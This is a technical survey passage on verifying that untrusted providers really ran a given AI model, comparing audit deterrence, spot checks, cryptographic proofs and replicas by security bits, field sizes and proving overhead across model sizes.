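A protocol need not run every job twice if the chance of a second run deters cheating. In Zhang and Wang's protocol, a provider deposits a stake and answers requests alone. With probability p, the audit rate, a randomly chosen second provider repeats the job. If the answers differ, the other participants vote on who was wrong, and the loser pays a penalty S.

Roughly speaking, cheating does not pay if the audit rate times the penalty exceeds the gain from one dishonest answer. For an exact condition, let R be the payment for an answer and C the cost of computing it. An honest provider earns R − C. A provider that computes nothing and makes up an answer earns R if no audit follows and loses S if one does, so on average it earns (1 − p)R − pS. Honesty pays better if

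p > C / (R + S).

If a fraction r of the possible auditors would cover for the provider, the condition becomes

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)).

Zhang and Wang set R to 1.2 times C, S to 150 times C and r to 10%. With these values, the protocol has to audit 0.735% of answers, or one in 136. If an answer costs one cent to compute, the provider receives 1.2 cents for it and loses $1.50 when caught cheating. Without collusion, a provider that cheats at an audit rate of 1% loses 0.31 cents per answer on average, while an honest one earns 0.2 cents. At an audit rate of 0.5%, the cheater would earn 0.44 cents, more than the honest provider.

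Zhang and Wang's protocol penalizes any mismatch, so every provider has to use reproducible arithmetic for every request, audited or not. If that arithmetic is as slow as RepOps, it adds far more computation than the audits do, and the total would exceed the 0.735% that Zhang and Wang present as the whole computational overhead.

The protocol pays auditors because relying on volunteers lets some cheating persist. In rival schemes, volunteers earn a reward only if they catch a cheater, so when cheating is rare, checking is unprofitable and they do less of it. Zhang and Wang calculate that in such a scheme, about 1% of answers would be fraudulent and go undetected, even with a reward of 100 times the computing cost.

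Deterrence weakens quickly if the protocol cannot collect the penalty. The next table keeps the other numbers from the example.

| Penalty actually collected | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | 0.735% |
| 75 cents | 1.5% |
| 15 cents | 6.9% |
| Nothing | 93% |

With no penalty, the provider risks only its payment for the answer, so the client has to run almost every job twice. The deposit also has to cover all the answers a provider can give before the first audit finishes. If the provider fakes 10,000 answers in that time, audits will catch about 74 of them, and a single deposit of $1.50 amounts to 2 cents per caught answer.

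A provider can gain much more from cheating than the computation it saves. Suppose a false answer is worth $1,000 to the provider because someone will trade on it or install the code it contains. With a penalty of $1.50, the protocol would have to audit 99.85% of answers to deter cheating. Keeping the audit rate at 1% would require a penalty of about $99,000 per answer. Zhang and Wang's general theorem includes a term for such gains, but they obtain their 0.735% by assuming that a cheater who escapes an audit gains only the ordinary payment.

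Some attackers have little or nothing to lose from a penalty. An intruder who takes over an honest provider's server does not care if the provider loses its deposit, and a government that wants to plant one false answer may consider any realistic penalty a small expense.

Auditors and replicas also need the model, so Song rules out staking and refereed delegation for a company that keeps its weights private. Song also objects to attestation because it ties the scheme to particular GPUs and does not extend to other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

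## What each extra bit of security costs

If a tenth of providers are dishonest, a client who compares replicas needs about six more full runs of the model to gain 20 bits of security. Spot checks and cryptographic proofs add the same 20 bits with far less overhead, because the provider runs the model only once at any security level. Some of that overhead rises steadily with each bit, while some stays flat for dozens of bits and then jumps.

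### Samples per bit in a spot check

A provider that makes a share s of the parts bad escapes k random samples with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. If it can try Q times, with a new sample each time, its chance of getting through at least once is at most Q(1 − s)ᵏ. A client who accepts an error of ε therefore needs Q(1 − s)ᵏ ≤ ε, and solving for k gives

k = ln(Q/ε) / (−ln(1 − s)),

rounded up to a whole number. One more bit of security halves ε. This adds ln 2 to the numerator, so it takes ln 2 / (−ln(1 − s)) more samples.

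| Bad share s | Samples for one more bit | Samples for 20 more bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 39 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 1,379 |

The percentage increase is the same for every s, but a client who wants to catch small deviations starts from many more samples.

Doubling the number of tries Q costs as many samples as halving ε. Song gives the samples needed per pool for two retry budgets and two error levels, with s = 0.5:

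| Provider's tries | Error 2⁻²⁰ | Error 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2³⁰ | 51 | 71 |
| Up to 2⁶⁴ | 85 | 105 |

Each count is one higher than the formula gives because Song reserves half of the accepted error for other ways the proof can fail.

The design has three pools, so each extra bit of security takes three more samples. A proof with an outside random seed needs 153 samples to keep the error at 2⁻²⁰ over 2³⁰ tries. A public non-interactive proof needs 315 to keep it at 2⁻⁴⁰ over 2⁶⁴ tries. Only 102 of the 162 extra samples cover the larger number of tries. The other 60 lower the error from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻⁴⁰, so a client who wanted the lower error with an outside seed would need 213 samples.

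The proving work seems to grow almost in proportion to the number of samples. Song's 315-sample proof for Qwen3-0.6B had 5.25 billion committed values, but 2.36 billion of these belonged to a lookup method that the newer prover doesn't use. The remaining 2.89 billion are about twice the 1.47 billion in the 153-sample proof. The two proofs covered different answers, so this comparison is approximate.

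A client can also increase the number of samples in just one of the pools. In the non-interactive mode, catching a provider that breaks the sampling rule for a tenth of the tokens takes 691 samples in the token pool. If the other two pools stay at 105 samples each, the total is 901, compared with 2,073 if all three pools used 691.

### What an outside seed buys, and from whom

If the client releases an outside seed only after the provider has committed, the provider can no longer try out samples in private. The client stores the commitment and the seed, and the verifier rejects any proof that does not match both. This requires one more message from the client but almost no extra data.

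A budget of 2³⁰ tries is still generous because the provider now gets only one draw per released seed, so it would cover about a billion audits over the life of a service. By Song's method of counting, a client who cares about one answer and draws one seed needs only 21 samples per pool for an error of 2⁻²⁰.

An outside seed saves more when the computation consists of a few large parts. Suppose the provider spoils 81 of the 161 candidate segments in the largest run of *Seal, Then Sample*, and the client wants an error of 2⁻⁴⁰. With one draw from an outside seed, the client needs 34 random segments. If the provider can instead make 2⁶⁴ private attempts at the draw, the client needs 67.

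A client who generates the seed does not have to trust anyone else. A third party who receives the proof later has to trust that the client kept the seed secret until the provider had committed. Otherwise, a provider could pose as its own client, choose a convenient seed and produce a worthless proof that looks valid. If the seed comes from a public source of random numbers instead, everyone has to trust the source's operators and whoever recorded that the commitment came first. The 315-sample proof requires none of this trust, so it is more suitable for a regulator or for publication.

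The outside seed determines only which parts the provider has to prove. The provider still derives later questions in the proof by hashing and can retry those in private, so Song keeps a stricter target of 2⁻¹⁰⁶ per attempt for the rest of the proof. Of these 106 bits, 64 cover the retries, 40 give the final security level, and 2 are a reserve because several kinds of error share the total.

### Field size: free bits, then a jump

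With a full cryptographic proof, a verifier can still accept a false claim if the random point it tests, or the positions it opens in an error-correcting code, happen to miss the error. A larger field makes the first failure less likely, and opening more positions makes the second less likely. Song's proofs of sampled parts use the same methods, and their published parameters show how the overhead of each changes.

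If a false claim passes at D points in a field of size |F|, its chance of passing at a random point is D/|F|. Song's basic field has just under 2⁶⁴ elements. A quadratic extension, whose elements are pairs of these numbers, has about 2¹²⁸. To keep the chance below 2⁻¹⁰⁶ in the extension, D must stay below 2²², or about four million. One lookup, on the table that lists every part of the computation, has a D of about 2³¹·⁸, so the chance would be about 2⁻⁹⁶, ten bits short of the target.

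Song therefore uses a cubic extension with about 2¹⁹² elements, each a triple. This raises the permitted D to 2⁸⁵. Every lookup stays below 2⁵², so the error is below 2⁻¹⁴⁰. Song moved to the cubic field to make up ten missing bits, but could lower the target error by another 20 bits without needing a larger field.

Moving from pairs to triples of 64-bit numbers increases the work of a textbook multiplication from four 64-bit multiplications to nine. Each element also grows from 16 to 24 bytes. The trace can stay in the base field, so these increases apply only to values that the prover computes from the random points.

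Designers can avoid a larger field by repeating only the weak test with new random points. They can also use "grinding", which makes the prover search for a number whose hash begins with a given number of zero bits before it gets its next question. An honest prover does this search once per protected question, but a cheater has to repeat it for every retry. The verifier checks the result with a single hash. Requiring 20 zero bits is practical because the search takes about a million hashes, but each further bit doubles the honest prover's work, so 40 bits would take about a trillion.

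### Opened positions

The error from the code falls by a fixed factor with every position the verifier opens. For the committed weights, Song opens 123 columns. Each misses a false row with probability at most 0.55, so all of them miss it with probability at most 0.55¹²³, or about 2⁻¹⁰⁶. The 0.55 is the sum of 0.25, because different rows agree in at most a quarter of their encoded positions, and 0.3, because the setup proof guarantees proper encoding in only 70% of the columns.

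Other parts of Song's design have different miss rates and need different numbers of positions:

| What the code protects | Miss rate per position | Positions for 106 bits | Extra positions for 20 more bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, in each proof | 0.55 | 123 | 24 |
| Weights, in the setup proof | 0.70 | 206 | 39 |
| Stored keys and values | 0.76 | 268 | 51 |
| The proof's own values, newer prover | 0.5625 | 128 | 24 |

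Hiding the witness also raises the number of positions in Song's first prover from about 157 to about 168, because the random numbers that conceal it make the code slightly less efficient.

In an ordinary hash-based proof, each opened position adds its values and a path of hashes to the file. With a tree of about a million leaves, the path is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Opening 24 more positions adds about 15 KB of hashes, which the verifier also has to recompute.

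By contrast, the prover checks Song's weight columns inside the proof to keep them secret, so more columns mean more committed values. In the 315-sample proof, this check accounted for 12 million of the 5.25 billion values, so 24 more columns would add about 0.05% to the total.

Opening more positions also added very little to the measured time and file size. Song ran the 153-sample proof with 100 and then with 128 code queries, which raised this part's proven security from 83 to 106 bits per attempt. Total time was 571 seconds with 100 queries and 570 with 128. Checking took 10.7 and 10.8 seconds, and both proofs fitted into the same padded file size of 8 MiB.

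The time barely changed because the provider does its main arithmetic before the queries arrive. It runs the model, encodes the trace and hashes it before learning which positions the verifier will query. Answering a query then mostly means looking up stored values and hashes. Taking more samples in a spot check increases the proving work, but not the work of running the model and recording its trace.

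Verifying matrix products directly leaves even less of the extra work to the provider. In the protocol of Merbaum and colleagues, only the client does more work to gain more bits of security.

### Proven and conjectured bits

The number of queries a designer needs depends on which mathematical statement the security claim relies on. Hash-based proofs save work by mixing many rows with random coefficients and testing only the mixture. This could hide errors, because those in two bad rows might cancel in some positions. A "proximity gap" theorem limits this risk. Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Proximity Gaps for One-Point Algebraic Geometric Codes* that, for a given distance, either every mixture is that close to a valid codeword or only a small share are.

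The larger the distance for which such a theorem holds, the more errors each query can count on finding. Most systems use Reed–Solomon codes, which encode a row by treating it as a polynomial and listing the polynomial's values at many points. The rate R is the original length divided by the encoded length. Three distances matter:

- Up to (1 − R)/2, at most one codeword is close enough to be the intended one. This is the unique-decoding range.
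- Up to the Johnson radius, 1 − √R, there may be several close codewords, but only a few.
- Capacity, 1 − R, is the theoretical limit.

If the distance is δ, each query misses with probability 1 − δ. The next table gives the number of queries needed for 128 bits of security from this source of error alone. The last two columns are lower limits, because a real design must stay slightly below the Johnson radius or capacity.

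| Rate | Unique decoding | Johnson radius | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 309 | 256 | 128 |
| 1/4 | 189 | 128 | 64 |
| 1/8 | 155 | 86 | 43 |

A lower rate reduces the number of queries, but the provider has to encode and hash more data. At rate 1/8, the encoded rows are four times as long as at rate 1/2.

Many designers used to rely on conjectures that the security argument works almost up to capacity, which halves the number of queries compared with the Johnson radius. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, proved several of these conjectures false. This removed the basis for the advertised security levels, although it did not show how to forge any particular system's proofs. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, warned that a system advertised at 100 bits might have only 80.

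In 2026, mathematicians recovered much of the lost range in theory. *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave an efficient method for finding all codewords near a damaged one, at distances approaching capacity. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed-Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) then proved proximity gaps, the property that proof systems need, at any fixed margin below capacity.

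These theorems are compatible with the disproof because the power of the code length n in Jeronimo's error bound can grow as the gap from capacity shrinks, whereas the failed conjectures had the same power at every gap. This growth makes the theorem hard to use at practical sizes. For a code of length 2²⁰ over a 128-bit field, an error of n⁶/|F| would leave only about 8 bits of security.

According to *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (2026), the decoding result also requires a field built from a prime larger than the number of original entries in a row. Binary fields, which some fast proof systems use, do not qualify because they are built from the prime 2. For these fields, counterexamples by Dao, Kominers and colleagues rule out a general bound of the desired form beyond the Johnson radius.

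Another option is to switch to a different code. *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps* (2026) describes nearly optimal guarantees for folded Reed–Solomon codes, which bundle several field elements into each position. These codes need fewer queries, but each query opens more field elements.

### The price of reaching the Johnson radius

A designer who relies only on proven results can still use the Johnson radius, but needs a larger field, which offsets part of the saving in queries. The known error bound there is proportional to n/(η³|F|), where η is how far below the radius the design stays. At rate 1/4 and a target of 128 bits, a design with η = 0.05 needs 149 queries and a field 13 bits larger to offset the factor 1/η³. Reducing η to 0.01 lowers the number of queries to 132 but increases the extra field size to 20 bits.

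The factor n also reduces security. Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*, put the typical loss at 20–30 bits, which designers make up for with a larger field or more grinding. Li and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Ben-Sasson and colleagues with reducing the factor from n² to n.

Chiesa and colleagues almost eliminate the factor by changing how the verifier mixes rows. The verifier multiplies the entry at position x of a row by α + βx, where α and β are random numbers, instead of multiplying every entry by the same α. For a code of length 2²⁰ and rate 1/4 over a field of size 2¹²⁸, this lowers the error bound from 2⁻¹⁰⁸ to about 2⁻¹²².

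In a worked example of a small protocol with 160 queries and a target of 128 bits, the old method needed a 160-bit field and an 80 KiB response, while the new one needed a 136-bit field and 68 KiB. The new method also has the verifier send one more number and do one more multiplication per query. The result covers only one step of a proof, so a designer still has to account for the other errors before claiming 128 bits for a whole system.

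Song's figures show how much the choice of theorem can change a security claim. The newer prover uses rate 1/8 and allows as few as 72 queries, which gives 60 bits of security per attempt by the unique-decoding argument. The same settings would give up to 108 bits at the Johnson radius, enough for the target of 106 bits, but Song calls the reliance on that range provisional. The run with 128 queries reaches the target by the unique-decoding argument, although Song still assumes that the analysis applies to the way this prover combines codes of different sizes.

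### Targets for provable security

The clearest public targets come from Ethereum, a blockchain whose developers want members to check short proofs of each block instead of repeating its computation. In July 2025, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked for 128 bits of security and proofs under 300 KiB, but would accept 100 bits for the first months. It planned to tighten the rules on conjectures later.

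After the disproofs, Kadianakis set new milestones based only on provable bits of security. The targets are 100 bits with proofs of at most 600 KiB by the end of May 2026, and 128 bits with proofs of at most 300 KiB by the end of the year. With the same code and theorem, the second target requires 28% more queries, but the size limit is half as large. Kadianakis expects more compact commitment schemes, a little grinding and better recursion to make this possible. Recursion, in which the provider proves that it checked other proofs, makes the final proof smaller but adds computation.

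In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation acknowledged in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) that deployed systems reach their full 128 bits of security only if the still-unproven conjectures hold. It invited people to use AI agents to raise one proven bound, with Lean checking each submission. The foundation also offers $1 million in prizes for settling the main conjectures. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the open questions.

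Size limits matter much less for proofs of inference. At rate 1/2, moving from the capacity conjecture to the proven Johnson radius adds 128 queries at 128-bit security. The hashes for these extra queries take up 80 KiB in a single tree with a million leaves. That is more than a quarter of Ethereum's 300 KiB limit but only 0.4% of FlashProve's 18.78 MB proof. Designers of inference proofs therefore have little reason to save queries by relying on an unproved conjecture.

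### Twenty more bits, scheme by scheme

The table below compares what 20 more bits of security require in schemes whose error can be calculated. It leaves out fingerprints, whose detection rates apply only to tested deviations, and attestation, which has no setting for adding bits of security. CheckNet would need roughly 100 more bithash bits, which would add security only against a provider that guesses.

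| Scheme | Setting | Provider | Verifier | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot check by Song, half of a pool bad | 51 to 71 samples per pool | Up to 39% more proving | Probably little change | None while the proof fits its 8 MiB file |
| Spot check by Song, a tenth of a pool bad | 336 to 468 samples per pool | Up to 39% more proving, from a much higher start | Probably little change | May need a larger file |
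| Hash-based proof, rate 1/8, unique decoding | 24 more queries | Almost none | 24 more openings to check | About 15 KB of hashes per large tree |
| Hash-based proof, field too small | Quadratic to cubic extension | About twice the multiplications per large-field product | Same increase per product | Large-field values grow by half |
| Hash-based proof with grinding | 0 to 20 bits | About a million hashes per protected question | One more hash per question | A few |
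| Merbaum and colleagues, two repetitions | 21 to 41 rows per repetition | None | About twice the work to prepare a challenge | None |
| Slalom | Two to three checks per layer | None | Half as much checking again | None |
| Replicas, a tenth dishonest | About 6 more replicas | 6 more full runs | 6 more answers to compare | 6 more answers and commitments |

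## How overhead grows with model size

Adding 20 bits of security takes a few dozen extra openings, and this number is about the same for small and large models. Most of the remaining overhead depends on the model. Setup grows with the number of weights, a client's checks grow only with the number and width of the layers, and proofs barely get longer.

### The expected growth

In a model with L layers that work on lists of d numbers, where d is the model's width, most weights are in matrices whose sides are proportional to d. The number of weights therefore grows with L × d², while the number of intermediate values for each token grows only with L × d. Attention adds more intermediate values, because each layer has several attention heads that compare tokens independently, and every head produces one number for each pair of tokens.

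| Quantity | Should grow with |
|---|---|
| Proving: weights | Weights that the batch uses, counted once per batch |
| Proving: trace outside attention | Tokens × layers × width |
| Proving: attention | Tokens² × layers × heads |
| Proof size | Very slowly, often with the logarithm of the trace |
| Setup and storage | All weights, used or not |
| Client that delegates matrix products | Tokens × layers × width |

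A common shortcut for the provider's work is tokens times active parameters.

The attention row can be checked against Solberg's counts for Qwen2.5-32B. The trace contains 20.2 million committed values per token for a text of 4,096 tokens, and 36.8 million for one of 16,384. The model has 64 layers with 40 heads each, so each token requires 2,560 attention values per earlier token. A token in the longer text has 6,144 more earlier tokens on average, so the count should rise by 15.7 million values per token. It actually rose by 16.6 million.

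Excluding attention, the trace has about 234,000 values per token per layer. A layer's weight products take 488 million multiplications per token, so the provider commits to one value for every 2,100 multiplications. In attention, it commits to one value for every 256 multiplications. Attention should therefore require about eight times as much proving work per multiplication as the rest of the model.

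Overhead relative to plain inference should fall as layers get wider, because doubling the width quadruples the weights but only doubles the intermediate numbers. But it should rise with context length, because attention then makes up more of the computation.

The timings only partly support the second prediction. Proving one text of 16,384 tokens took 397.5 seconds, 57% longer than proving four texts of 4,096 tokens. But the overhead fell from 45 to 41 times plain inference, because Solberg's serving engine also slows down on long texts. That engine computes attention in exact integer arithmetic and is slower at prefill than standard software. For a single text of 4,096 tokens, the overhead is 50 times plain inference on Solberg's engine and about 90 times plain inference on a standard 8-bit server.

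### From GPT-2 to 70 billion parameters

*Seal, Then Sample* covers the widest range of model sizes. The table shows proofs of the first and last segments plus two or three random ones.

| | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.1 billion | 70 billion |
| Machine (proofs on CPU) | Laptop | 128-core server | Server with 256 threads |
| Machine's memory | 18 GB | About 1 TB | 2 TB |
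| Segments proved | 5 of 27 | 4 of 47 | 5 of 163 |
| Committing and proving | 28.0 s | 159.1 s | 1,259 s |
| Proof size | 916 KiB | 1.25 MiB | 4.34 MiB |
| Checking | 0.16 s | 1.5 s | 46.3 s |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, memory use peaked at about 387 GB while loading the weights and stayed around 60 GB while committing to them. The paper gives no peak memory figure for the proving stage.

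From GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B, the number of parameters grows 565-fold, proving time 45-fold and proof size about fivefold. The paper treats these as three separate measurements rather than one scaling curve because the machines and file formats differ. The proved share of the model also falls from 19% to 3%. If all segments within a model were the same size, the five proved segments would contain about 94 times as many weights in the large model as in GPT-2. The larger machine may explain why proving time grows less than that. Proving all 47 segments of TinyLlama took 1,256 seconds, almost exactly as long as proving five segments of the 70-billion-parameter model.

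Dividing proof time by inference time is misleading here. The proof took four times as long as inference for GPT-2, but less than 3% as long for the large model. However, the large model's inference ran on a single thread and took 13.5 hours. A normal server would need seconds, and the proof would then take hundreds of times as long as inference.

A more controlled test on the same laptop fixed the number of tokens at 128 and varied only the width of an artificial feed-forward block, the part of a layer that expands and then shrinks each token's list of numbers.

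| Width | Weights | Proving | Peak memory | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.53 million | 1.6 s | 0.55 GB | 121 KiB |
| 1,024 | 8.4 million | 6.0 s | 2.8 GB | 145 KiB |
| 4,096 | 134 million | 25.1 s | 8.4 GB | 170 KiB |

As the number of weights grew 253-fold, proving time and memory grew about 15-fold, and proof size grew by only 40%, as expected. Proving time grew more slowly than the number of weights partly because fixed work makes up much of the total for small blocks. Doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 quadrupled the number of weights and multiplied proving time by 2.5, so extrapolating the average trend to large models would underestimate proving time.

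As predicted, increasing GPT-2's context length from 16 to 256 tokens tripled the proving time of an attention segment and doubled that of a feed-forward segment. At 128 tokens, both took about the same time to prove.

### Matrix width and the delegating client

With the method of Merbaum and colleagues, the client's work on a matrix product should grow with the width, and the server's with its square. In a single-threaded test on square matrices, they compare the client's time, including masking the input to keep it private, with the time to compute the product directly.

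| Width | Direct product | Client's work | Speed-up | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.02 ms | 0.14 ms | 0.14 | 0.01 s |
| 1,024 | 0.25 ms | 0.41 ms | 0.62 | 0.28 s |
| 2,048 | 1.99 ms | 0.78 ms | 2.5 | 1.5 s |
| 4,096 | 8.24 ms | 1.56 ms | 5.3 | 7.9 s |
| 8,192 | 31.7 ms | 3.19 ms | 9.9 | 44.5 s |
| 16,384 | 135 ms | 7.27 ms | 18.6 | 273 s |

Delegating a matrix multiplication saves the client time only above a width somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048. If the client doesn't mask its input, it breaks even at about 1,024 and is 34 times faster at 16,384. GPT-2's layers are 768 wide, so delegating most of its products would slow the client down. Qwen3-32B's layers are 5,120 wide, well within the range where delegation helps.

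The client's work grows 18-fold when the width grows 16-fold, as expected. Preprocessing time grows faster than Merbaum and colleagues predict. As the width increases from 1,024 to 16,384, the number of weights rises 256-fold but preprocessing time rises 971-fold, probably because large matrices no longer fit in the processor's fast memory. Without the provider's published result, a client at the largest width would save 128 milliseconds per product and need more than 2,100 products to recover the 273 seconds of preprocessing.

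The client's storage depends on the total number of matrices, including those a particular token doesn't use. The precomputed challenges and scaling factors take up 84 MB for Qwen3-32B and 1.2 GB for Llama 4, because every expert in Llama 4 has its own matrices.

### Full proofs compared

The most useful unit for comparing full-proof systems is seconds of proving per token per billion active parameters. For example, zkLLM took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens and 13 billion parameters, which comes to 0.030.

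*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) separately proves the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token of an answer and reaches about 174 tokens per minute on GPT-2. If this was the 124-million-parameter version, proving takes about 2.8 seconds per token per billion parameters.

| System | Model (active parameters) | Tokens | Hardware | Proving | Seconds per token per billion |
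|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (history) | GPT-2 (81.3 million) | Unclear | 128 virtual CPUs | 3,652 s | – |
| zkLLM (history) | Llama-2-13B (13 billion) | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 803 s | 0.030 |
| ZKTorch (history) | 7-billion-parameter model | 1 | CPU | 2,646 s | 378 |
| NanoZK | Attention part of one layer, width 256 | Unclear | One CPU | 184 s | – |
| *Seal, Then Sample*, all segments | TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | At most 8 | CPU server | 1,256 s | At least 143 |
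| FlashProve, one request | Llama 4 (16.2 billion) | 1,024 | H100 GPU | 58.8 s | 0.0036 |
| FlashProve, 24 requests | Llama 4 (16.2 billion) | 24 × 1,024 | H100 GPU | 223 s | 0.00056 |
| Solberg, one text | Qwen2.5-32B (32.5 billion) | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 0.00069 |
| Solberg, four texts | Qwen2.5-32B (32.5 billion) | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 253 s | 0.00048 |
| Solberg, one text | Qwen3-30B-A3B (3.3 billion) | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 84.7 s | 0.0063 |
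| Solberg, four texts | Qwen3-30B-A3B (3.3 billion) | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 182 s | 0.0034 |

Proving has become far faster since 2024. On a large dense model (one in which every token uses all the weights), Solberg's prover is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as zkLLM's A100.

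Dividing by the number of tokens distorts the comparison when there are few of them, because much of the proving work depends only on the weights. On TinyLlama, doubling the maximum context from 8 to 16 tokens increased proving time by only 4%, which would almost halve the figure in the last column. ZKTorch's 378 seconds is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a long text.

The systems also differ in security level, numerical precision and what they prove. Unlike Solberg's prover, zkLLM and FlashProve do extra work to hide the weights. FlashProve's figures are for proving one output token, while Solberg checks every generated token, as well as where the answer stops and any random choices made in sampling. Solberg's integer model uses 8-bit inputs for its matrix products, while FlashProve starts from 4-bit weights. All these times exclude setup.

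A difference of 20% or even a factor of two in the last column therefore doesn't show which prover is better, but the gap between about 0.03 and 0.0006 is too large to explain easily in the same way.

### Why mixtures of experts are cheaper to prove

Like FlashProve, Solberg's prover covers only the experts that each token uses. Solberg's two Qwen3 models have similar total sizes, but Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, and about a tenth of its weights, for each token.

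| Text | Qwen3-32B (dense) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 84.7 s | 30% |
| Four of 4,096 tokens | 485.7 s | 181.9 s | 63% |
| One of 16,384 tokens | 668.7 s | 265.7 s | 60% |

The middle figure for the dense model is uncertain because its three runs ranged from 462 to 512 seconds, and Solberg could not find out why.

The savings are well short of 90% because some of the proving work does not shrink with the number of active experts. Attention takes as much work to prove as in any other model with the same layers and heads. The prover must also tie the proof to the commitment for all 30.5 billion weights. One token uses few experts, but a long text uses almost all of them. With 4,096 tokens, each expert handles 256 tokens on average.

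With more tokens, this shared work is spread over more of them. A straight line through the times for one and four texts gives about 52 seconds of shared work and 32 seconds per text for Qwen3-30B-A3B. For the dense Qwen2.5-32B, it gives 39 seconds of shared work and 54 seconds per text. FlashProve's gain from batching fits the same pattern, since even a single request of 1,024 tokens uses nearly all of Llama 4's experts, with about eight tokens going to each.

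Setup work depends on the total number of weights, so using a mixture of experts does not reduce it. FlashProve took 2,324 seconds to commit to 400.7 billion parameters, or 5.8 seconds per billion. zkLLM needed 76 seconds per billion for its 13-billion-parameter model, and *Seal, Then Sample* needed 321 seconds per billion for TinyLlama and 151 for Llama-2-70B. Song's setup proof for Qwen3-0.6B contains 8.67 billion values, about 14 per parameter. At that rate, a model with 400 billion parameters would require a setup proof with almost 6 trillion values, even if each token used only a few percent of the weights.

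### Splitting a model by layer

A prover that proves the whole model at once has to hold the entire trace. For Qwen2.5-32B and 16,384 tokens, the trace would take about 2.4 terabytes at four bytes per value. Each layer's output depends only on its own weights and the previous layer's output, so a provider can prove the layers separately and link the proofs with shared commitments, as in spot checks.

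In NanoZK, this reduces peak memory roughly by the number of layers. It also requires two proofs per layer, each about 3.5 KB whatever the width, so a 12-layer model needs about 83 KB. The soundness errors also add up. Wang calculates a total error of 102 × 2⁻¹²⁸ for 32 layers, which reduces security by less than seven bits.

Checking time is a bigger problem than proof size. NanoZK's attention proofs stay short as width grows, but the time to check one rises from 13 milliseconds at width 16 to 3.4 seconds at width 256. For a model with twelve layers of width 256, checking the attention proofs alone would take about 41 seconds.

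NanoZK's proving time for attention grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Between widths 16 and 256, it rises from 0.9 to 184 seconds, a factor of about 200, while the number of weights grows with the square of the width, or 256-fold. Proving the feed-forward part takes 6.3 seconds at all widths from 64 to 768 because NanoZK gives it a fixed number of rows, and small models leave many of them empty. The time would therefore not stay constant for arbitrarily large models.

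Splitting the proof by layer also fails when a single layer needs more memory than the machine has. At width 256, a combined attention and feed-forward proof exceeded the test machine's 64 GB. The GPT-2 times for NanoZK are projected at about 68 seconds per layer on a GPU and 14 minutes for 12 layers. *Seal, Then Sample* cites measured results for zkComposer, which cut peak memory on GPT-2 by a factor of up to 8.1 by proving the parts one after another.

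Separate proofs can also run in parallel. On a single processor, Wang measured a speed-up of only 2.66 times, because the parallel jobs competed for the same fast memory. Gailly and colleagues spread the work over several machines, which reduced the memory each machine needed and raised throughput to up to 1,855 tokens per minute.

Solberg gets most of the memory saving while still producing a single proof. The prover goes through the model twice and holds the trace of only one layer at a time. For Qwen2.5-32B run on 16,384 tokens, it used at most 72 GiB of GPU memory and 175 GiB of host memory. Attention still limits text length, and a test with 32,768 tokens ran out of GPU memory within the first few layers.

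### The trend in each family

| Family | Relative overhead in larger models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Full proofs | Probably falls with width and holds with depth | Counts of committed values, with little timing evidence |
| Spot checks with a fixed number of samples | Falls with depth | Proved segments become a smaller share of the model |
| Client-checked matrix products | Falls with width | Measured up to width 16,384 |
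| Reruns and replicas | Holds | Each check repeats the same inference |
| Secure hardware | Probably falls | Fixed delays matter less when each GPU command does more work |

The timing evidence for full proofs is weak because published times for most systems cover only one or two large models. Solberg cites 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on GPT-2, against 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 105 times as many parameters but took only 51 times as long, which is consistent with overhead falling as models grow. However, the source of the GPT-2 figure does not give the token count.

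The overhead of spot checks falls with depth only if the client wants to catch a provider that corrupts a fixed share of the model. To keep the same chance of finding a single bad segment, the client has to increase the number of samples in proportion to the number of segments, so the overhead no longer falls.

When the verifier checks an answer by rerunning the model, the hardware it needs can increase suddenly as models grow, even if the overhead ratio stays constant. Once the model no longer fits on the verifier's machine, the verifier needs more GPUs, even to check a single short answer.

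## Choosing a setting for a given budget

Before comparing overheads, a deployer can rule out most schemes by asking, in order, who holds the weights, which deviation would cause harm, how soon the check must finish, and which resource is scarce.

Secret weights rule out fingerprints, reruns and streamed intermediate results, unless the provider lets an auditor near the model.

Which answers need checking depends on what kind of cheating would do harm. A random sample is enough if the provider might cheat on many requests to save money, but every important answer needs checking if someone might alter just one.

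The deadline for verification matters most when the client will act on the answer. Attestation and streamed results can give assurance before the client reads the answer, while a full proof takes a minute or more. An audit a week later may reveal that the provider cheated, but it cannot reverse a payment the client has already made based on the answer.

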